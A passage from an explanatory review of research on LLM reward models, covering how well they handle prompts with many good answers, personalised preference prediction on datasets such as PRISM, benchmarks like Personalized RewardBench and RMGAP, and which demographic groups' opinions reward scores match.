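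The comparison also can't show that the margin caused the gain. The "before" column gives results for the model OpenAssistant released. For the "after" column, Padmakumar and colleagues trained a fresh copy of DeBERTa-V3, tried a range of learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation data. They don't report results for a model retrained in the same way with every margin set to 0. Retraining can change accuracy a lot. OpenAssistant's documentation lists two versions of its large DeBERTa-V3 model, which matched 56% and 69% of Anthropic's labels.

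### Newer reward models

No published study seems to have repeated this comparison on newer reward models with the same split between prompts with one correct answer and prompts with several, and the same measure of agreement with population shares. A few later studies come close.

In *DualEval*, the proprietary reward model picked the human winner in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs, against 74% of its general-purpose pairs. The public model's figures were 71% and 60%. This is consistent with a drop in accuracy on prompts with several right answers, since mathematics questions usually have only one. The results on code fit less well. Developers can often check whether code works, yet both models did about as badly on it as on general-purpose prompts. In Frick and colleagues' larger set of votes, Athene-RM-70B was only two points more accurate on mathematics than overall.

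*Reward Auditor* (2025) altered test examples in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, then checked which reward models became less reliable. Few models became less reliable on mathematics and code, but many did on chat and safety. This suggests that superficial features affect reward models' judgments more when there is no clear right answer, although the test measures how stable those judgments are, not how well they match users' preferences.

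*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 models on pairs of creative writing matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Reward models that return only a score chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing, and language models instructed to judge did little better at 53.9%. But generative reward models that wrote out their reasoning reached 81.8%. Some reward models can therefore be accurate even when a prompt has many good answers, and at least on these pairs, readers' preferences were predictable enough for some models to learn.

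None of these three studies tests whether a reward model's confidence falls as people become more divided. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Diffusion Reward Models*, with a model that draws many possible scores for each response instead of giving one. They compared these scores with repeated human annotations and report that the scores formed more separate clusters as annotators disagreed more.

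## Predicting what one person will prefer

A reward model that adjusts its scores for each user can in principle predict preferences more accurately than any model that scores responses the same way for everyone. In tests on real people, though, this adjustment has helped only a little. Researchers usually have just a few dozen ratings from each person, and people don't always agree with their own earlier choices.

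The possible gain depends on why people disagree. In each of the invented populations below, response A gets 58% of the votes.

| Population | Best accuracy with one prediction for everyone | Best accuracy knowing the user |
|---|---|---|
| 58% of users always choose A, 42% always choose B | 58% | 100% |
| 60% choose A nine times in ten, 40% choose B nine times in ten | 58% | 90% |
| Every user chooses A 58% of the time | 58% | 58% |

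The last column is the average of max(p_u, 1 − p_u) over all users, where p_u is the chance that user u chooses A. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average is never lower than the best accuracy with one prediction for everyone. The gain from predicting each user separately is large if people have firm but opposite tastes, and zero if everyone is equally undecided. The three populations look the same in a dataset with one anonymous vote per pair, so measuring the gain requires many choices from the same identified people.

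### Ratings from identified people

The PRISM dataset gives each participant an anonymous identifier, so researchers can follow one person across several conversations. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the dataset's creators recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The British and American samples matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full dataset leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

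Participants wrote an opening prompt and saw answers from up to four of the study's 21 chatbots. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. The conversation then continued with the chatbot they had rated highest, which gave them two answers to rate at each later turn. The chatbots had instructions to keep answers under 50 words, to reduce the influence of length on the ratings.

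The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 5 conversations and 46 ratings per person. That is a lot for a dataset of this kind, but not much for learning someone's tastes across every topic they might raise. As on Chatbot Arena, only the person who wrote the prompt judged the responses.

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested how well an LLM judge could predict these ratings. They gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, each conversation up to the response in question and no other information about the participant. Participants gave an average of 82 to the responses they chose and 54 to the rest, a gap of about 28 points. The judge's scores for the same two groups differed by only about 5 points.

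Kawano and colleagues describe the judge as nearly blind to the participants' choices, but a cautious judge would also produce a small gap. This judge's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings. A judge with that correlation minimises its errors by staying close to the average, so that its scores vary only 0.40 times as much as the ratings do. It would then turn a 28-point gap into

0.40 × 0.40 × 28 = 4.5 points

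If the judge's scores varied as much as the ratings, the expected gap would be 0.40 × 28, or about 11 points. Both calculations assume that the scores are related to the choice only through the rating. The 5-point gap may therefore reflect appropriate caution. The correlation is a better measure than the gap of how little the judge could predict, because it means the scores account for only 16% of the variation in individual ratings.

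The same judge's average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the participants' average ratings across 63 groups of responses, one for each combination of chatbot and type of conversation.

### Correcting for how each person uses the scale

Some differences between people's ratings have nothing to do with which response they prefer. One person might give a good answer 95 and a poor one 70, while another gives the same two answers 60 and 20. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits without retraining the reward model, by fitting a line for each rater:

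predicted rating = slope × reward score + offset

The offset measures how generous the rater is, and the slope measures how much their ratings differ for a given difference in reward score.

A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each person's slope and offset towards the population average, a technique that statisticians call shrinkage. The person's own estimate gets a weight of

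weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. The more ratings someone has given, the smaller V is, and the more the method relies on that person's own data.

On PRISM, people's offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and individual ratings vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 24. The formula gives a person's own offset a weight of about 56% after 6 ratings and 91% after 46. If someone's first six ratings average 20 points above the population line, PEBS raises that person's predicted ratings by about 11 points.

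Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants, using a reward model trained on PRISM preferences. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors, which are similar to average errors but give more weight to large ones.

| Correction | Error on unseen ratings, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person, without shrinkage | 23.7 |
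| PEBS | 23.3 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line to all users' ratings. But the test ratings could come from the same conversations as the ratings used to fit the line. Raj also tested the method on conversations that were held out entirely, which better shows how it would do on a new topic, and the reduction fell to 5.88%. In both tests, predictions were still off by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale.

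Most of the improvement came from learning how generously each person rated responses. Correcting only this offset reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the responses. Similarly, knowing that a teacher marks harshly helps you predict a student's mark without reading the essay.

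PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Some of these results may be due to chance, since a person with few ratings can easily have an unrepresentative test set. But shrinkage also systematically hurts predictions for unusual people who have given few ratings, because it pulls their estimates towards a population they don't resemble. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters where such cases matter. With only about three ratings per person, the method did worse than using one line for everyone, and it needed five to do better.

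PEBS can't show that two people prefer different responses, however well it predicts ratings. For example, if the reward model gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, PEBS can't show that one person prefers A and another prefers B.

| Response | Reward score | Rater with slope 20 and offset 50 | Rater with slope 5 and offset 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 75 |

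The two raters get different numbers but the same order. A positive slope always preserves the order, so pairwise accuracy and the winner of best-of-N stay the same. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was very slightly negative. The reward model's pairwise accuracy in this test was 68.3% both with one line for everyone and with PEBS.

The correction can change the probability that a person prefers A, because a steeper slope widens the gap between the two scores. Raj reports that the Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7% on average, although it hardly changed for the typical pair. He attributes the improvement to a minority of users with unusual offsets. This explanation is puzzling, because the offset adds the same amount to both of a user's scores and so cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

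### Learning a different order for each person

To predict that two people prefer different responses, a reward model has to value the qualities of a response differently for each of them. Barreto and colleagues do this with a reward-feature model. It learns a set of features that all users share, and gives each user a weight for every feature:

score for user u = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

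Suppose one feature measures detail and another measures warmth. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. A user who gives both features a weight of 1 would score A at 2 and B at 1. A user who gives detail a weight of 0.2 and warmth a weight of 1 would score A at 0.4 and B at 1, and so would prefer B. In practice, the model learns its features from people's choices, and these features may not match anything a person could name.

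Once the model has learned the features, it can adapt to a new user by estimating only that user's weights. Barreto and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs. Given ten choices from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than guessing when given the same ten choices.

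This test favoured the method because the artificial users added up their likes and dislikes the same way the reward-feature model does and, unlike real people, never contradicted themselves.

According to the mathematical analysis in the same paper, collecting more choices from a fixed number of raters can't remove all the uncertainty about how well the model will do on other people. Under this analysis, it is better to spend a fixed budget on many raters with few choices each. But a dataset collected this way, though good for learning the shared features, may have too few choices from each person to estimate that person's weights.

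Generative reward models can instead use a written description of a person, based on their history. Ryan and colleagues (2025) proposed SynthesizeMe, which infers a persona from a user's past preferences and adds it to the judge's prompt. Their PersonalRewardBench tests reward models on choices by real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that one fixed persona is too rigid, since someone may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones in a casual chat. Their model writes a new persona and a weighted list of criteria for each request, then scores the responses against the list.

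P-GenRM also uses the preferences of similar users. It groups people by their inferred preferences. To score a response, it writes several sets of criteria for the user and for the most similar people in the group, then averages the resulting scores. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on tests of personalised reward models, and about 3% more from this averaging.

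These figures don't show how much accuracy comes from knowing the user. The 2.31% compares P-GenRM with methods that may differ from it in many other ways, and averaging several judgments can reduce random errors even if none is tailored to the user. On PRISM ratings, Raj found that P-GenRM reduced the error by 8.13% with whole conversations held out, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. This is some evidence that P-GenRM learns more than how generously a person rates, though better rating predictions don't guarantee better predictions of which response the person will choose.

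### What people say they want

A simpler way to learn someone's preferences is to ask them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants, born in 75 countries but living in only 35, said they wanted with the responses they rated highly. Before their first conversation, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89, creativity 70 and values 54.

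Scores near the top of the scale reveal little about how people differ, so Chen and colleagues mainly looked at which of seven qualities each participant rated above their own average. They then compared ratings of responses to the same opening prompt. This ruled out the topic and the rater's generosity as reasons one response scored higher than another.

The researchers measured each quality in two ways, and people's stated priorities matched their ratings on only one of them. The first measure was a feature of the response's text, chosen to match the wording of the survey question. People who gave a quality high priority did not favour responses that scored higher on that feature. The second measure was how other participants had judged the chatbot that wrote the response. People did favour responses from chatbots that others considered strong on the qualities they themselves prioritised.

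So participants' stated priorities did have some connection to their ratings, and the text features may have been poor measures of what people meant by words such as "creative". But the second measure gives every response from the same chatbot the same value. It could help decide which chatbot to offer someone, but it can't help a reward model choose between one chatbot's responses.

Features that the survey didn't cover, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as strongly related to ratings as the text measures of the seven qualities. For length, participants' written feedback was more informative than the priorities they stated in the survey, which didn't predict how much weight they gave length in their ratings. Those who asked for shorter answers gave it less weight, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave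 it more. A request such as "keep it shorter" may therefore be more useful to a reward model than a high importance score for helpfulness.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much each person's ratings depended on each text feature. People differed consistently, especially over length, but the individual estimates were poor because the median participant had only six conversations. Adding personal information improved accuracy on unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of what participants liked in general added 1.11 points. The small personal gain is compatible with real differences between people, which can be too hard to estimate from six conversations.

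### What personal data added for returning participants

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation by having 530 returning PRISM participants chat with four language models without knowing which was which. The first was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The second was a copy of it tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences. The third was a copy tuned on the same preferences together with a learned code for each participant, which indicated whose preferences to follow. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions, and for some participants it was a larger version of Llama.

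The experiment tested how much a person's own past preferences add to the group's. It didn't test a reward model's scores, because tuning used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Language model | Chosen as best after one response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
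| Tuned on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from pooling the participant's preferences with other people's. The individual codes added only 1.5 points. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between the two tuned models was small enough to be due to chance.

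The tuned models also wrote longer responses, which participants tended to prefer. After adjusting for length, the model with individual codes still had an advantage over the base model, while the other tuned model's advantage shrank more. Personal data may therefore matter somewhat more than the unadjusted difference suggests. The model with personal descriptions wrote the shortest responses, which explains much of its poor performance.

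Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gain from personalisation. Participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed it still described what they wanted. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that tuning on pooled preferences may already personalise responses somewhat. People tend to return to their own topics, so a model can learn what people who ask about a topic usually like without data on who is asking.

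### Simulated users

Recruiting the same people again is slow and expensive, so many studies of personalisation use software in place of users. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten public reward models as simulated users. They trained the reward-feature model on the choices of all but one, then tested whether it could adapt to the remaining one from 50 examples. The reward-feature model matched or beat models without personal features in most cases.

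A reward model trained on many people's votes roughly reflects their average opinion, so these models tend to agree with one another. To get enough disagreement, the researchers had to discard every example in which two or fewer models differed from the majority. They expect their method to have a larger advantage with real users, whose tastes vary more. That is possible, but real users are also less consistent.

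Other studies ask a language model to play a person. Kirk and colleagues could check how well this works because they had real people to compare it with. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, stated values and description of a good AI, and had it rank the same four language models. In one version, GPT-4o first read the participant's conversations with the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models, as it would have to in a study without human participants.

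The table compares these rankings with the participants' own. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so guessing scores 0 on average and perfect agreement scores 1. For rankings without ties, pairwise agreement is (1 + τ) / 2. The last row compares each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's τ | Pairwise agreement (calculated) |
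|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | about 79% |

Participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same session, so the last row probably overstates how well anyone could predict their choices on another day. The simulated users still scored far below it. A rule that always named the individually tuned model would have matched the participants' first choice in 31.8% of trials after one response. GPT-4o's 32.3% after its own conversations is for the final rankings, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is little sign that GPT-4o predicted individual preferences better than a rule based only on which model was popular.

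The simulation's estimates of the four models' average popularity again correlated almost perfectly with those from real participants (0.98 or 0.99). However, the version that read the real conversations ranked the two tuned models in the wrong order. A researcher relying on it would have concluded that individual codes made the model slightly worse, but real participants' ratings suggest they made it better.

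Part of the problem was GPT-4o's strong bias towards whichever model came first in the prompt. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while real participants did so 24% and 29% of the time. The order was randomised, so the bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it still distorted the individual rankings.

The simulated users also tended towards general policy debates, such as universal basic income, and their conversations were much more alike than those of real people. Real participants raised topics that GPT-4o avoided, such as abortion and Israel–Palestine, as well as news from after its training. A reward model that did well with simulated users might therefore fail on the requests where people differ most.

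GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer methods train simulators specifically to behave like people, so the GPT-4o results don't set a limit on what simulation can achieve. But a newer simulator would also need to be checked against specific people, since even GPT-4o passed when the researchers compared only averages.

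## Whether telling the reward model what a user wants helps

An LLM judge given an explicit list of a user's needs can pick the intended response almost every time, at least on machine-written test pairs. Reward models do much worse when they have to infer those needs from the user's history, and only moderately well when the prompt implies them. So they sometimes lack the information they need, which *Personalized RewardBench* mainly tests, and sometimes fail to use a preference that the prompt already conveys, which *RMGAP* tests.

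### Needs that the question leaves out

*Personalized RewardBench*, released in April 2026, takes its questions from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), an earlier test of personalised answers built from posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Each post has a title phrased as a question and a longer description of what the writer needs to know. The title serves as the prompt, the writer's earlier posts serve as the user profile, and the description stays hidden. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro turned each description into a list of points that a good answer should cover, usually about five. Two annotators checked the lists for 100 questions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average.

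*Personalized RewardBench* uses 2,830 of these questions, each from a different user. For each question, the open language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote two answers of up to 100 words. Its instructions for the "chosen" answer listed the user's needs as points to cover, and those for the "rejected" answer listed them as points to avoid.

One user asked, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The hidden needs included communication with the supervisor and a comparison of possible research methods. The chosen answer recommends that the student talk openly with the supervisor and propose a new direction. The rejected answer suggests changing the research and never mentions the supervisor.

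Without a user profile, Gemini-3-Flash picked the preferred answer in about 75% of pairs across all three subject areas. It also had the highest accuracy in any single area, 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development. GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71%, depending on the area. Among six conventional reward models, InternLM2-7B did best, with 66% to 75%.

### Why accuracy is above 50% without a profile

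Reward models that know nothing about the user score higher than the 50% that might be expected. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between personal needs and what most people want. For example, talking openly to a supervisor is sensible advice for most students. They attribute the remaining errors to needs that are specific to the user.

But the rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Human raters gave both answers high marks for quality, but in one subject area the chosen answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Suppose the rejected answer scored one point lower in two-thirds of pairs and the same in the rest, which would produce this gap. A reward model that noticed every difference in helpfulness and guessed on the ties would be right in

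67% + 33% / 2 = 83%

of pairs. The quality gap could therefore explain all of the accuracy above 50%.

The two explanations are hard to separate. An answer that ignores the supervisor is less helpful to almost anyone who asks that question. Either way, much of the benchmark tests general judgment, so the claim that its pairs differ only in personal preference is too strong.

Writing style may help a little too. A classifier that used only the frequencies of 150 common words, such as "the" and "of", told chosen answers from rejected ones 61% to 65% of the time. The researchers trained it on part of the benchmark, so this doesn't show that reward models rely on the same pattern. When they reworded every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that wording matters little. However, for five of the six models, the accuracies before rewording differ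 from those in the paper's main results by up to 7 points.

A more basic limitation of the design is that each question comes from one user and has one correct answer, so a reward model could in principle score 100% without treating any two users differently. A stronger test would include users who ask the same question but want different answers.

### Turning a history into criteria

The researchers then varied what the reward models knew about the user.

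| Information given with the question | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Up to 75.94% |
| The user's earlier posts | Lower than with no profile |
| Criteria inferred by a planner | Similar to no profile, and often higher |
| The user's true criteria | 98% to 99% for Gemini-3-Flash |

Adding the earlier posts lowered accuracy, even though they contained information about the user. The researchers attribute this to how conventional reward models are trained. The models learn from ordinary prompts and responses, not from examples that require inferring what someone's old posts imply about a new question. Someone's earlier posts about ethnomusicology may be of little use in judging whether they should confess to being bored.

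The planner is a language model that reads the question and the user's history and writes a list of likely needs. The reward model scores the answers against this list. The researchers trained the planner on LaMP-QA's separate training set, which has about 24,000 questions with their true criteria. The planner may have learned what people who ask a certain kind of question usually want, which would help even without the history. The comparison doesn't include a planner that sees only the question, so it can't show how much of the recovery comes from the user's history.

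Salemi and Zamani found a similar pattern when language models wrote answers instead of judging them. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it covered the user's needs. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.468 with the question alone and only 0.471 with relevant posts from the user's history. Its average rose to 0.534 when another model, called a planner, first turned that history into criteria, and fell to 0.374 with posts from a randomly chosen user. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, gained more from the raw history, going from 0.327 to 0.400.

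The near-perfect result with the true criteria shows that Gemini-3-Flash can apply explicit criteria for what a user needs. Its errors without the criteria come mostly from not knowing or inferring those needs. But this version of the task is very easy, because Qwen had used the same criteria to write the answers. Human raters gave the chosen answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 for meeting the criteria, and the rejected ones 0.12. Choosing between two answers that each meet some of a user's needs would be harder.

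Training reward models to use information about the user had mixed results. The researchers trained five kinds of model on Chatbot Arena votes, with and without short descriptions of the users, which a language model had inferred from their past questions. They built each kind on two sizes of Meta's Llama and tested it in all three subject areas. With the larger Llama, adding the descriptions raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases, by an average of 2.1 points across all 15. With the smaller one, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 15, by an average of 1.3 points. The highest accuracy, 71.15%, came from a Bradley-Terry model built on the smaller Llama without the descriptions. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of user information, because the Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe versions without the descriptions still received some context about the user.

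### Preferences that the prompt conveys

*RMGAP* describes the user's situation or need in the prompt, so the reward model doesn't have to guess preferences from a history. It started with 3,371 candidate prompts on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and kept 1,097 test items after construction and quality checks. For each item, language models wrote four responses to the original prompt in styles that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model read all four and wrote a new prompt to suit each one, without naming the style. Two paraphrases of each new prompt brought the total to 12 prompts per set of responses.

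In one set, all four responses explain armed robbery. Someone preparing legal documents asks for a precise definition, and the intended response is brief and formal. Someone else wants an explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers, and the intended response is long and chatty.

Every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model can't do well by recognising general quality. If it always scored the formal definition above the chatty explanation, it would rank them correctly for the legal request and incorrectly for the workshop. A model that ignored the prompt would therefore have a pairwise accuracy of exactly 50%, apart from ties.

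The best of the 24 reward models reached 69.97%. For any two responses, let b be the share of cases in which the model makes the right choice under both of their prompts, and c the share in which it makes the wrong choice under both. Then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + (b − c) / 2

An accuracy of 70% means that b is 40 percentage points higher than c. If c is zero, the model correctly changes which response it scores higher in 40% of cases and scores the same response higher under both prompts in the other 60%. So the preference in the prompt does affect the best model's scores, but often not enough to change which response scores higher.

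The information can also affect scores in unwanted ways. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, by changing only a demographic attribute in the prompt. The model gave identical responses higher scores on average when the prompt said "white" or "male".

### How one wrong comparison fails a best-of-four item

In a best-of-four item, the intended response has to outscore all three alternatives. Suppose the prompt asks for a legal definition of armed robbery, and a reward model gives the four explanations these invented scores.

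| Response | Score | Intended response scores higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and formal (intended) | 2.1 | – |
| Long and chatty | 0.8 | Yes |
| Informal and simple | 1.2 | Yes |
| Long and formal | 2.4 | No |

The model gets two of the three comparisons right, for a pairwise accuracy of 67%, but it fails the best-of-four item because it would return the long formal response. If it made one such mistake on every prompt, its pairwise accuracy would still be 67%, but its best-of-four accuracy would be zero.

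If a model were right in 70% of comparisons and its errors were independent, it would get all three comparisons in an item right about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The best models reached about 49% because their errors tend to occur together. For example, when Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B failed an item, the intended response lost to an average of 1.8 of the three alternatives.

| Reward model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
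|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, separate scores | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, marks out of ten | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of answering "yes" | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |

The last column shows how often a model ranks all four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so three random rankings would all match about once in 576 tries. Skywork's 57.95% is far above that, but rewording still changed its ranking for about 42% of prompts.

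This measure needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the longest response first would be perfectly consistent. A model also fails if it swaps its two lowest-ranked responses, which would make no difference to best-of-N. The low figures for judges that rank all four responses may exaggerate their sensitivity to wording. Those judges saw the responses in a random order each time, which may have caused some of the changes.

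Accuracy also depends on how the score is obtained from a language model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pairwise accuracy of 30% when it gave marks out of ten, far below guessing, because the benchmark counts equal marks as errors. Qwen2.5-7B reached 44% with marks out of ten, but 67% when the score was its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether each response was good. A language model may therefore have more information about which response fits than its marks show.

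Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of two language models that reviewed whether each prompt suited its intended response, but it ranked that response first only 47% of the time when it wasn't told which one was intended. In the armed robbery example, a lawyer could reasonably prefer the long formal response, which explains the elements of the crime more fully. The response intended for the teenagers never covers the consequences of armed robbery, although the prompt asks for them. The researchers inspected 20% of the items themselves but don't report how often people choose the intended response, so it's unclear how far below human performance 49% is.

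### Constructed preferences and real choices

Researchers who construct the preferences themselves know which response is meant to be right and can change one feature at a time. Salemi and Zamani argue that a user's choice between a few responses may be a poor guide to what that user wants, because the best response may not be among them. Written descriptions of what a user needs avoid this problem, and they don't change from day to day, as people's choices can.

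But no one in these tests chose a response for themselves. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that each LaMP-QA user has a history but no preference labels. The Stack Exchange writers never saw the answers in *Personalized RewardBench*, so it is unknown whether they would have preferred the ones that met their stated needs. They might not have, since PRISM participants' stated priorities matched their ratings on only one of two measures. *RMGAP* doesn't start from real users' preferences, and it acknowledges that prompts and responses written by people might change how reward models rank.

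The constructed pairs also leave out many of the trade-offs people face. In each pair, one answer meets nearly all of a user's needs and the other almost none. A real user might have to choose between an answer that covers every point and one that is easier to read. The 100-word limit in *Personalized RewardBench* also removes much of the variation in length, although verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

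In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 19 judges with and without user profiles on 800 pairs of answers from the logs of a widely used Chinese AI assistant. Users had either chosen between two answers or asked for a new one. Each profile gave broad facts about the user, including age group, education, region, device type, and how often they liked or disliked answers. The researchers also sorted the pairs by why the preferred answer was better.

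| Why the preferred response was better | Average change with the profile | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised the user's present state | −0.7 points | 6 of 19 |
| It inferred an underlying need | −1.9 points | 6 of 19 |
| It matched the user's preferred style | +10.7 points | 19 of 19 |
| It respected a long-term preference | +1.7 points | 10 of 19 |

The four groups are the same size, so the average gain was about 2.5 points. The profile consistently helped only with style. Without it, the 18 judges that hadn't been specially trained averaged 53.6% on the style pairs, barely better than guessing, while ten human annotators averaged 80.7%. Annotators reviewed the data without seeing the profiles. If the human figure comes from that review, people could often tell from the conversation alone which style a user would prefer, and most of the judges failed to use information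 they already had.

Training made a bigger difference than the profile. Hong and colleagues trained a generative judge to compare two responses, using cases where users had asked for a new answer. It matched 76.9% of users' choices without the profile and 81.9% with it, close to the human average of 82.7%. A Bradley-Terry model, which was trained on the same kind of data but scored each response separately, matched only 59.5%. Some of the judge's accuracy may come from recognising regenerated answers, since its training data treated the newer answer as the better one.

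The researchers also used this judge to compare answers that AI assistants had written with and without the user's profile. The judge preferred the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time when it couldn't see the profile, and 54.8% of the time when it could. Replacing the profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that change, so a little over half of the effect depended on having the right information about the user, and the rest came from adding profile text of any kind.

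## Whose opinions reward models score highest

Reward models' scores match the views of some demographic groups better than those of others, but it is not yet clear which groups. The most direct study compared reward scores with survey answers, but its measure can make a model with no preference among the answers look well aligned. Research based on people's ratings of text points to different groups than the survey study does.

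### From scores to opinions

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. OpinionQA sorts the respondents into 60 groups by characteristics such as age, income, religion and political party. Each model received a question and its list of options, followed by one of the options as if a chatbot had given it as a response, and scored that response. For example, one question asks whether it will be good or bad for the country when minorities make up most of the population, and one of the scored responses was "A very good thing".

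A group's answers are percentages, while a reward model returns a separate score for each option. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the softmax function, the same calculation that the Plackett-Luce model uses for several responses. The alignment between a reward model and a group is then

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

For OpinionQA, the distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the other. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1.

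Suppose a question has four options, from "very good" to "very bad", and a reward model gives them scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. In one group, 70% of people choose "very good", 20% the next option, and 5% each of the last two. The distance between the model and the group is the sum of the gaps between their running totals. After the first three options, the model's totals are 64%, 88% and 97%, and the group's are 70%, 90% and 95%. The gaps add up to 0.093 before rounding. Dividing this sum by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of 0.97.

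Elle also measured alignment with PRISM participants, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options.

### The ranking of groups

On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, a reward model from Peking University, to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model. Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups.

On OpinionQA, the order of groups by alignment was similar from one reward model to another, with the rank correlation between two models averaging 0.67 across all groups. The models aligned best with people from the American South and those with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who gave their party as "Other" also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked lower.

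Agreement between models on how to rank groups varied by characteristic, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 for income, 0.83 for political party, 0.42 for education and 0.05 for citizenship. Citizenship has only two groups, citizens and non-citizens, so any two models either agree completely or disagree completely. An average of 0.05 over the 21 pairs of models means that five models put one group first and two put the other first. The figure for gender, 0.43, corresponds to a split of six to one. With so few models, either split could easily be due to chance.

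The ranking was less consistent on PRISM, where the correlations within characteristics ranged from 0.08 to 0.66. Elle reports a significance test for differences between groups, but gives the same test statistic, 295.7, for both datasets. The datasets have different questions and different people, so identical results are unlikely, and at least one of the two is probably a mistake.

The models differed more when Elle tested them for stereotypes. In BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, the right answer is sometimes that nobody can tell. For example, a Christian and a Muslim both flee a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Beaver never gave the "nobody can tell" answer the highest score. UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ, yet on StereoSet, another bias test, it preferred stereotyped sentences for every type of group.

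### Asking the model to take a group's side

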